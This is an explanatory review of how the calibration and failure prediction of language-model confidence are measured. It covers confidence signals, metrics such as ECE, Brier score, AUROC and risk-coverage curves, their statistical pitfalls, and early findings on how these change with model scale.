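# Calibration and failure prediction in language models, and how they change with model scale

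## What calibration and failure prediction mean

A large language model can attach a confidence to each answer, which is a number from 0 to 1, or a percentage, meant as the probability that the answer is right. Calibration is how closely these confidences match how often the model is right. Failure prediction is the use of the same confidences to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Both matter because false answers tend to be as fluent as true ones, and a low confidence can warn the reader that an answer may be false. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) cites a system that invented several court cases, which led to formal sanctions against two lawyers.

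In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared four models and reported that calibration and failure prediction both improve as models become more capable. A year later, Plaut and colleagues tested 14 models using a different measure of confidence. They found that the more accurate models were better at failure prediction but not better calibrated.

### Right answers, wrong answers and the two targets

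Measuring calibration or failure prediction requires marking each answer right or wrong. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, since the chosen letter either matches the key or does not. A few replies contain no recognisable choice, and Plaut and colleagues marked those wrong. Free text is harder to mark. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) first check whether a reply contains a reference answer word for word. Failing that, they accept it if the two strings are nearly identical, and then if enough of their words overlap. They had to add special rules for dates because the standard checks penalised a full date where the reference gave only the year.

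Marking errors of this sort tend to count correct answers as wrong. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) had a person check 200 automatic marks. Five were mistaken, and all five were correct mathematics marked wrong because of formatting. Marking too strictly lowers measured accuracy, which makes a model look overconfident.

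With the marks in hand, take all the answers to which a model attached 80%. If the model is calibrated, 80% of them are right, and the same goes for every other value it uses. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the condition as

Pr(right | confidence = p) = p.

Calibration describes groups of answers. A single answer is right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 80% was the appropriate confidence for it.

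A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. Overconfidence is the more common complaint about chat models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the confidence a model gives to an answer when it is presented as the model's own and when it is presented as the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, whether it was right or wrong. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when they were presented as the user's and as high as 60% when they were presented as the model's.

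Failure prediction depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. It is perfect if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Plaut and colleagues call it correctness prediction, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term discrimination.

Two hypothetical models show that good calibration and good failure prediction don't always occur together. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no better than chance at identifying the 30 errors because it is the same for every answer. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose confidence is 90% on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one. A cut-off at 85% catches every error. But if this model also gets 70 of 100 questions right, it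 is poorly calibrated, because its average confidence is 87% and none of the answers it gives 80% confidence are right.

Anyone with a few marked answers can calibrate the 0.9-and-0.8 model by replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0. No relabelling can make the constant-70% model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same confidence.

Calibration and failure prediction are related. If confidence is calibrated and varies from answer to answer, then answers with higher confidence are right more often, by definition, so confidence separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree. But it separates them poorly when it stays close to the model's average accuracy, which happens with real models too. Ghosh and colleagues studied small models of the Qwen2.5 family on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. Confidence that the models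 wrote out had about half the calibration error of confidence drawn from repeated sampling (0.037 against 0.070), but it was also only half as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the written confidence never went above 0.50 after calibration.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

A model can have several confidence scores, because researchers extract them in different ways. A question from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) can illustrate four of these methods: "Who was the first president of the United States?" The options are (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson.

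**Answer probability.** A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Before each token, its output layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. If the model answers B and that letter had a probability of 0.93, the answer probability is 0.93. Plaut and colleagues searched each reply for the first "A.", "B." and so on, and recorded the probability of that letter. The method is harder to use without lettered options, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but split the probability between them.

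**P(True)** avoids the problem of paraphrase by asking the model to judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues first asked the model a question without giving options, and it answered with, say, "George Washington". They then showed it the question and this proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model gives to A is its confidence. On short-answer tasks, the method worked better when the prompt also listed several other answers the model had given to the same question.

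Answer probability and P(True) both require token probabilities. Anyone can compute these for a model whose weights are public, but for a closed model they are available only if the developer's programming interface (API) returns them, and such access has been shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini returned token probabilities at version 2.5 Pro but stopped from 3.0 Pro on, and that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. Access can also depend on which API is used. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) had to use Gemini through Google's Vertex AI service because the native API did not return the probabilities.

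**Stated confidence.** The prompt asks for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100, and the model replies with something like "B, 90%". Papers often call this verbalized confidence. It is popular largely because it requires access only to the model's text input and output. In one of the many variants, which Xiong and colleagues tested, the model lists several guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability is taken as the answer.

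A model's stated confidence depends heavily on how it is requested. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence once as a number from 0 to 100 and once as a choice among five labels, from certain to no idea. The rank correlation between the two was 0.13, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. If both formats measured the same quantity, the correlation should be close to 1.

**Sample agreement** estimates confidence by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how often the original answer returns. If four of five samples are "George Washington", the confidence in that answer is 0.8. Xiong and colleagues used five samples. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning. Lamb and colleagues drew ten samples and used a second, smaller model to judge whether two answers imply each other, so that "Shylock" and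 "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" count as one. Sample agreement also needs only the model's text output, but five samples take about five times as much computation as one. Because it measures stability, a model that repeats the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

These signals are not interchangeable, though much of the literature treats them as if they were. In the Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues studied, stated confidence had a rank correlation of only about 0.09 with signals from repeated sampling and from the models' internal activations. The study covers one family of small models, so the exact figure may not hold for others. Still, a finding about stated confidence needs to be tested on answer probability before anyone assumes it applies there.

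It also matters when confidence is measured, especially in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Finlay and colleagues point out that confidence before the working and confidence after it estimate different things. Before the working, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question, so if it would succeed in 6 attempts out of 10, its confidence should be 0.6. After the working, its confidence should reflect whether the particular answer it reached is right. Answer probability measures this later confidence. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) notes that the model produces the answer token after its reasoning, so the probability depends on what the reasoning contained. A confident mistake early in the reasoning can therefore give the final answer letter a probability close to 1.

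### What each target is good for

If a model is calibrated, a user can work out the risk of error from its confidence. An answer given with 95% confidence has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the user can decide whether that is acceptable for a pub quiz or for a dose of medicine. Calibration also provides a rule that a machine can apply. According to Plaut and colleagues, if a calibrated model answers only when its confidence is above 1 − ε, the chance of a wrong answer is at most ε.

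Calibration also gives the right cut-off for other stakes. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and a pass scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 2, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds. Ghosh and colleagues gave their models these terms. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions where they stated a confidence of 90 or higher, so they were not deciding whether to answer according to their stated confidence.

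These guarantees hold only where the predictions are calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict which trivia questions they would answer correctly. The predictions were very well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion.

Failure prediction requires only that wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones, which helps in choosing which answers to withhold or send to a person. A firm whose staff can check one answer in ten can send them the tenth with the lowest confidence. If the firm wants a fixed cut-off, it must find one by testing on marked answers, because an uncalibrated 0.85 can't be read as an 85% chance of being correct. A small sample can be enough. Plaut and colleagues chose their cut-off from 20 marked questions, and letting the models pass below it improved scores substantially with a penalty of either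 1 or 2 for wrong answers. Poor calibration is therefore a much bigger problem for a user who sees only a percentage than for a system that filters answers, where a little marked data is enough to set the cut-off.

### Pretrained models and chat models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. The result is called a pretrained model or base model. In post-training, developers use examples of instructions being followed, human feedback or reinforcement learning (training by reward) to turn it into a chat model, the kind the public uses.

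Pretraining trains a model to give each next token a probability that matches how often it occurs. Reinforcement learning, as Kadavath and colleagues observe, tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Their well-known results on calibration come almost entirely from pretrained models, and those of Plaut and colleagues come entirely from chat models, so the two sets of results can differ without contradicting each other.

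The training stage also limits which signals are available. When Ghosh and colleagues asked a pretrained model to choose among their five confidence labels, it used essentially two, "certain" and "no idea", so they had to leave its stated confidence out of the comparison. Studies of stated confidence therefore mostly use chat models, and an older paper on pretrained models usually differs from a newer one on stated confidence in both model type and signal.

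### Scale and capability

Scale means a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the amount of its training data, or the computing power used to train it. Capability means how well the model performs, measured in practice by its accuracy on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many studies don't keep the two separate, often because companies no longer publish the figures for scale. Xiong and colleagues give 13 billion parameters for Vicuna and 175 billion for GPT-3, but say only that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are larger.

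Within a single series of models, parameter count and capability mostly rise together. Kadavath and colleagues trained models of 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so any trend across them is a trend in size. Across series, the link is weaker. Plaut and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answered 58.6% of the questions correctly, nearly the same as the 58.3% for the older Llama 2, which has about nine times as many parameters (70 billion). These two models would be side by side on a plot of calibration against accuracy but far apart on a plot of calibration against parameter count.

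Another drawback of using capability to judge calibration is that calibration already compares confidence with accuracy. Xiong and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer while its accuracy rises from 28% to 90%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 62 percentage points to zero, but the model's confidence is unchanged and still can't help identify errors.

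## How calibration and failure prediction are measured

A small example shows how the usual measures work and where they disagree. Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five answers, four of them right, and 0.6 to the other five, three of them right. Model B assigns 0.7 to all ten. Model C assigns 0.99 to its seven right answers and 0.91 to its three wrong ones.

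### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy at each value of confidence, but a finite test rarely has many answers at the same value. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) therefore groups answers into bins, which are ranges of confidence such as 0.8 to 0.9. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident model lie below it. Model A has one point on the diagonal (confidence 0.6, accuracy 0.6) and one below it (confidence 0.9, accuracy 0.8).

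A basic reliability diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only three answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) prints the count beside each bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

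ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |aₖ − pₖ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the accuracy in that bin and pₖ its average confidence. Model A's ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, and model B's is 0.

Model C's ECE depends on the number of bins. With ten bins of equal width, all its answers fall between 0.9 and 1, where the average confidence is 0.966 and the accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is 0.266. With twenty, the seven right answers (confidence 0.99) and the three wrong ones (confidence 0.91) fall in separate bins. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 0.01 and 0.91, and the ECE rises to 0.280.

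Two variants give more weight to large gaps. Maximum calibration error is simply the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.1 for model A. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (aₖ − pₖ)² )

The RMS version of ECE is 0.07 for model A. For model C it is 0.27 with ten bins and 0.50 with twenty, so it is even more sensitive to binning than ECE. Kadavath and colleagues consider the RMS version better motivated in theory but less widely used.

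Real models can come close to model B, which has a perfect ECE but uninformative confidence. Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It gave every answer 100% confidence and got 93.6% right, for an ECE of 0.064. Müller and colleagues warn that ECE can be deceptively low whenever confidences fall in a narrow range near the model's average accuracy.

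### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score needs no bins. With pᵢ as the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. A model with accuracy *a* that always gives *a* as its confidence scores *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.21 for model B. Model A scores 0.205. Model C scores 0.249, hardly better than the constant 0.5, because its three wrong answers each have a squared error of 0.91² = 0.83.

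If all the answers in a group share the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ / n)(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ / n)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part is the calibration error, which is the square of the RMS error above. (The literature calls it "reliability", although a high value is bad.) The second part is resolution, which measures how much the groups' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy. Higher resolution is better. The last part depends only on the overall accuracy.

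For model A the sum is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210. Its calibration error is smaller than its resolution, so it scores better than model B, for which both are zero. Model C has the highest resolution possible at 70% accuracy, 0.210, but its calibration error is larger, at 0.249, so it scores worse than model B.

Researchers usually compute this split using bins, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does with reasoning models, which makes it approximate. With ten bins, all of model C's answers fall into the same one, so its resolution appears to be 0 and the parts add up to 0.281 instead of 0.249. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* also uses a different version of the score, which sums the squared error over every answer option and so ranges from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

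### AUROC and precision-recall

To measure failure prediction alone, pair every right answer with every wrong one and count how often the right answer has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ · tied pairs) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Model A's 7 right and 3 wrong answers form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Its four right answers at 0.9 have higher confidence than its two wrong answers at 0.6, which gives 8 wins. Another 10 pairs are ties, which count as half a win each, and the remaining 3 are losses. The AUROC is therefore (8 + 5)/21, or about 0.62. Every pair is a tie for model B, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a win for model C, which gives an AUROC of 1.

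AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, with one point for each cut-off. The area equals the pair count.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC instead of ECE because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and sample agreement is coarse. With five samples, for example, agreement can take only six values from 0 to 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the scale or spacing of the values, though coarse values produce ties.

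A precision-recall curve focuses on either wrong answers or right ones. The curve for wrong answers starts with the least confident answer and adds the rest in order of increasing confidence. At each step, precision is the share of the answers included so far that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers included so far. Xiong and colleagues call the area under this curve AUPRC-Negative. AUPRC-Positive is the equivalent for right answers, starting from the highest confidence.

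An uninformative confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any accuracy, but an AUPRC-Negative equal to the error rate. For model B that is 0.3, and model A scores only 0.37. This makes precision-recall areas hard to compare between models of different accuracy. On GSM8K, Xiong and colleagues measured an AUPRC-Negative of 0.964 for Vicuna and 0.650 for GPT-4, although Vicuna's AUROC was close to chance at 0.521 and GPT-4's was 0.810. Vicuna's AUPRC-Negative was higher because nearly all its answers were wrong, so almost any method of picking out errors would have scored well.

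### Risk-coverage curves

A system that withholds its least confident answers has a coverage (the share of questions it answers) and a selective risk (the error rate among those answers). With a cut-off τ,

selective risk = wrong answers with confidence ≥ τ / all answers with confidence ≥ τ

Lowering the cut-off step by step traces the risk-coverage curve. Model A has a risk of 20% at half coverage and 30% at full coverage. Model B answers everything or nothing, so its risk is always 30%. Model C can answer seven questions without an error, and no ordering could do better. At best, a model of accuracy a has perfect accuracy up to a coverage of a, and accuracy a/coverage beyond it (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*).

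The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. If each tied answer counts at its group's error rate, averaging over one to ten accepted answers gives an AURC of 0.235 for model A, 0.300 for model B and 0.065 for model C.

Unlike AUROC, this area reflects accuracy as well as ranking. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives the same confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, but its risk is 5% at any coverage, far below model A's. The two approaches agree more closely when models are equally accurate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, in this case, one model's ROC curve dominates another's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does.

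*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC puts too much weight on the most confident errors. If one of ten answers is wrong, the error adds 0.01 to the area when it has the lowest confidence and 0.29 when it has the highest. The highest-confidence error adds more because the risk is 100% when the system accepts one answer, 50% when it accepts two, and so on.

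Their alternative divides the accepted errors by all questions, including those the system declined. The same error then adds between 0.01 and 0.10, in proportion to its position. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to this measure substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of the datasets. Traub and colleagues also report that subtracting the best possible area from AURC, the usual correction for accuracy, doesn't fully remove its dependence on accuracy. Measures of metacognitive efficiency are another attempt to remove this dependence.

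### Turning confidence into a decision

The area-based measures are averages over every cut-off, but a deployed system uses only one. With the same payoffs as before (1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong one), the confidence threshold for answering is c/(1 + c), which is 1/2 for c = 1, 2/3 for c = 2 and 4/5 for c = 4.

At c = 2, model A answers only the five questions at 0.9 and scores 4 − 2 = 2. Models B and C answer everything and score 7 − 6 = 1. Model C scores poorly only because its confidence is on the wrong scale. If labelled examples are used to raise its threshold above 0.91, it declines its three wrong answers and scores 7. Labelled examples can't improve the scores of models A and B, because 2 and 1 are already the best they can get.

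Miscalibration lowers scores more as the penalty c for a wrong answer rises. At c = 4, model B abstains on every question and scores 0. Model A answers the five questions on which its confidence is 0.9 and also scores 0. Model C answers every question and scores −5.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.05 | 0 | 0.266 |
| ECE, twenty equal-width bins | 0.05 | 0 | 0.280 |
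| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 | 0.249 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AURC | 0.235 | 0.300 | 0.065 |
| Score at c = 2, threshold 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Score at c = 2, threshold from labelled examples | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Model B is best on ECE, model A on the Brier score and model C on AUROC, so if a study reports only one of these metrics, the model that ranks first depends on which metric it reports.

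### Recalibration and temperature scaling

AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so applying a strictly increasing function to them doesn't change it. ECE depends on their values, so the same function can improve it. Subtracting 0.91 from model C's confidences and dividing by 0.08 turns them into 0 and 1. The AUROC is still 1, while the ECE and the Brier score fall to 0. Lowering model A's 0.9 confidences to 0.8 also brings its ECE to 0, but its AUROC stays at 0.62 and its Brier score improves only from 0.205 to 0.200.

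A change to the confidence scores is guaranteed to preserve the AUROC only if it is strictly increasing. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, fits a function that never decreases but has flat sections. Answers with different scores become tied if they fall on the same flat section, and this can change the AUROC.

Temperature scaling is another common method, and it needs the scores (logits) behind the model's answer probabilities. It divides the logit z of every option by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

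new confidence = maxₖ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and makes the model less confident, and one below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct options on a set of labelled questions. *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, for instance, mostly uses 300 questions and tries 311 temperatures between 0.1 and 50. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one image classifier with 100 classes.

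Temperature scaling can affect failure prediction when there are more than two options. With two options it can't, because the confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same T preserves the ranking of questions by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with images and four classes, in which each row lists the model's probabilities before scaling.

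| | Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.3 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 |
| Image B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 |
| Image C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 |

At T = 1, the model is most confident on image A, but that image's second most probable class is close behind the top one, at 0.40. Image B's top class is twice as probable as any of its other classes. Lowering the temperature exaggerates these ratios, so at T = 0.3 confidence is higher on image B than on image A. At T = 3, confidence is slightly higher on image C than on image B. This second change in ranking is more relevant to chat models, because they tend to be overconfident and correcting overconfidence requires a temperature above 1.

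It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking, and that only methods using richer features of the input improved ranking meaningfully. They also cite earlier studies that disagree, one finding that temperature scaling can help selective prediction and another arguing that calibration may harm it. An AUROC computed after temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions should therefore not be used in place of one computed before it.

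### Bins and small samples

The number of bins can make ECE too high or too low. Wide bins make it too low when errors within a bin cancel. Suppose answers given with 82% confidence are right 90% of the time, and an equal number given with 88% confidence are right 80% of the time. Both groups are off by 8 points, but in a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the gap is zero. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that ECE with 15 bins underestimates calibration error for some combinations of model and data.

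Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each holds few answers, so its measured accuracy is noisy. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations add together instead of cancelling. If Model B's true accuracy were exactly 70%, its ECE on ten questions would average 0.11, and it would get exactly seven right, giving an ECE of 0, only 27% of the time. Chance alone produces an average gap of 8 points in a bin of 20 answers with a true accuracy of 70%, and still 2.6 points in a bin of 200.

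Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating answers from models whose true calibration error they knew and comparing that error with the ECE. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which systematically appeared to have a large calibration error when tested on 200 examples with 15 equal-width bins. A small test set can therefore make a real improvement in calibration between model sizes look smaller than it is, because the better-calibrated model's ECE is inflated more.

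Roelofs and colleagues found that estimates of calibration error were less biased when bins held equal numbers of answers than when they had equal width. The best number of bins grew with the sample size. They recommend two alternatives to plain ECE. One estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The other keeps adding equal-count bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They used the measures to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by plain ECE gave the best method for three classifiers, and choosing by the rising-accuracy version gave it for seven.

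Recent work has begun to give this practice a theoretical basis. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive bounds on the bias for both kinds of bins and use them to find the number of bins that minimises the bias. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides an interval for the squared version. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a separate classifier to predict the outcome from the model's probabilities, then measuring the gap on fresh data. For the absolute gap, the classifier only has to determine whether the model is over- or underconfident at each point, which is easier than estimating by how much.

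Studies of language models compute ECE in different ways. Kadavath and colleagues and Plaut and colleagues use ten equal-count bins, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* uses ten equal-width bins, and Guo and colleagues use 15. Kadavath and colleagues also draw their calibration charts from the probabilities of all the options but compute ECE from the top option alone. A difference of a few hundredths between ECEs from separate papers may therefore come from the method.

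### Ties and rare errors

Equal-count bins work badly when many confidences are the same. If model B's ten answers are split into ten bins of one answer each, every right answer has a gap of 0.3 and every wrong one a gap of 0.7, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.42 even though the model is unchanged.

Round-number confidences can fall exactly on the edge between two equal-width bins, so their grouping depends on which bin includes the edge. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge of each bin but not the lower, so with ten bins a confidence of 0.90 is grouped with 0.85. Under the opposite rule, it would be grouped with 0.95. This matters for stated confidence because Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly used multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. With so few values, the simplest remedy is to give each value its own bin.

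Tied confidences also distort ranking measures if the software breaks ties by the order of the data file. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found this fault in existing AURC code, which treated every answer as a separate step even when several shared the same confidence. A second program had no proper endpoint for the curve, which favoured methods whose most confident group was large. The paper's corrected version takes one step per distinct confidence and extends the curve to zero coverage at the last measured risk.

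The uncertainty in an AUROC depends more on the number of errors than on the number of questions. Model A made three errors, and if its one wrong answer at 0.9 confidence had been at 0.6, its AUROC would be 0.79 instead of 0.62. On a more realistic test of 200 questions, confidence scores unrelated to correctness would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04 if 100 answers were wrong and 0.09 if 10 were wrong. With 10 wrong answers, an AUROC anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.68 would therefore be unsurprising. More capable models make fewer errors on a given test, so their AUROCs are the least certain, and claims about scale depend on them most.

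Pooling different tasks can also make a model appear to predict its failures even if its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within any one task. For example, a model might get 90 of 100 easy questions and 50 of 100 hard ones right, with a confidence of 0.9 on every easy answer and 0.5 on every hard one. Its AUROC is 0.5 on each set but 0.74 on the two together, because its confidence identifies the harder set. Plaut and colleagues computed an AUROC for each dataset and then averaged them to keep the larger datasets from dominating, which also avoids the pooling problem.

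### Marking errors

Marking a right answer wrong affects the measures of both calibration and failure prediction. If the marker rejects one of model C's right answers, the ECE rises to 0.366 and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.875, because one of the most confident answers now counts as an error.

Marking right answers as wrong distorts AUROC most for accurate models. The hand check by Ghosh and colleagues found such mistakes in 2.5% of marks. At that rate, a model that is truly right on 95% of questions would be marked wrong on 7.5%, and a third of those errors would be false. If marking mistakes are unrelated to confidence, false errors rank no differently from other right answers, and a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as ⅔ × 0.90 + ⅓ × 0.50 = 0.77. For a model that is right 28% of the time, the same rate of mistakes would lower 0.90 only to about 0.89. Strict marking could therefore hide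 an improvement in failure prediction as models become more capable.

Unreadable replies have a smaller effect in the other direction. Plaut and colleagues marked them wrong and recorded their confidence as zero, so each one counts as a perfectly predicted error. Only 0.3% of replies were unreadable, mostly from weaker models, so they can hardly have changed the results. But this rule could noticeably raise the score of a weak model that often ignores the answer format.

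### What to report

A study should report accuracy, a calibration measure, a ranking measure and the number of wrong answers for each model and dataset. It should accompany the ECE with a reliability diagram that includes counts, to show whether the model used a full range of confidences or only two or three values. It also needs to state the type of confidence and the prompt that produced it, the number and kind of bins, how it handles ties, and which version of the Brier score it uses. A study that recalibrates the confidence or chooses a threshold should do so on questions separate from the test and report the results before and after.

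Each measure also needs a confidence interval. Müller and colleagues use the bootstrap, which redraws the test answers at random with replacement 1,000 times, recomputes the measure each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. This shows the sampling variation but doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE. A study that samples several answers to each question should redraw whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. To compare two models, it should use the same redrawn questions for both and report an interval for the difference.

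Finally, evaluators should check a sample of the marks by hand and publish how often correct answers are marked wrong and how often wrong answers are marked correct. They should start with confident answers marked wrong, because a marking mistake there distorts both the Brier score and the AUROC the most.

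## Pretrained models of increasing size

The belief that calibration improves with size comes from a few studies from before 2025 that compared smaller and larger models of the same series. The most detailed is by Kadavath and colleagues. Researchers had studied how size affects calibration before then, and the first well-known finding was that larger models are worse calibrated.

### Image classifiers and question answering

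Guo and colleagues trained ResNets, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In one set of experiments they increased only the number of layers, and in another only the width of the layers. Both changes raised ECE substantially, even though larger networks tend to make fewer errors. A 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. These two networks differ in more than size, so the experiments that changed only depth or width are better evidence of the effect of size.

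Guo and colleagues offer a likely explanation but don't claim to have proved it. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by raising its confidence. A larger network can push the loss lower, so it ends up more confident on average, including on new images that it gets wrong. In one run, the loss on test images rose late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

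Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, reported the opposite for language models. They tested T5, which learned by filling in words missing from web text, and UnifiedQA, which is T5 with further training on question-answering datasets. Both came in versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They calculated a model's confidence in each candidate answer by dividing the probability of the answer's full text by the sum of the probabilities for all the candidates.

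| | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 11B | ECE, 3B | ECE, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, main multiple-choice tests | 31.3% | 35.9% | 0.231 | 0.206 |
| UnifiedQA, main multiple-choice tests | 76.9% | 81.6% | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| T5, harder test | 26.8% | 27.4% | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| UnifiedQA, harder test | 43.7% | 47.9% | 0.222 | 0.175 |

The larger version was more accurate and better calibrated in all four comparisons. Jiang and colleagues noted that this conflicts with the image results and attributed the difference to data. A ResNet soon learns all it can from CIFAR-100's 45,000 training images, whereas a language model trains on so much text that the amount of data doesn't limit it, and extra parameters help it model the text better.

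Two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, and Jiang and colleagues still judged the models poorly calibrated overall. Most of UnifiedQA's confidences were close to 0 or 1. Simple corrections could also make up for part of the advantage of size. After another round of fine-tuning, followed by temperature scaling on separate datasets, the 3B UnifiedQA was better calibrated than the 11B on the harder test, with an ECE of 0.075 against 0.098. On the main tests, the 11B was still better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.036 against 0.049.

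### Multiple choice at four sizes

The 2022 BIG-bench paper analysed a wide range of models on a large, varied suite of tasks built by a collaboration of researchers. According to Kadavath and colleagues, it showed that calibration improves with model size. They then ran all of the suite's multiple-choice tasks on their own four pretrained models, which range from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters and were each trained on 850 billion tokens.

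By default, BIG-bench lists the options without letters, and the model has to write out its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues first changed this format by putting a letter before each option and having the model reply with the letter alone, so that each option corresponded to a single token. Calibration was better with letters than in the default format.

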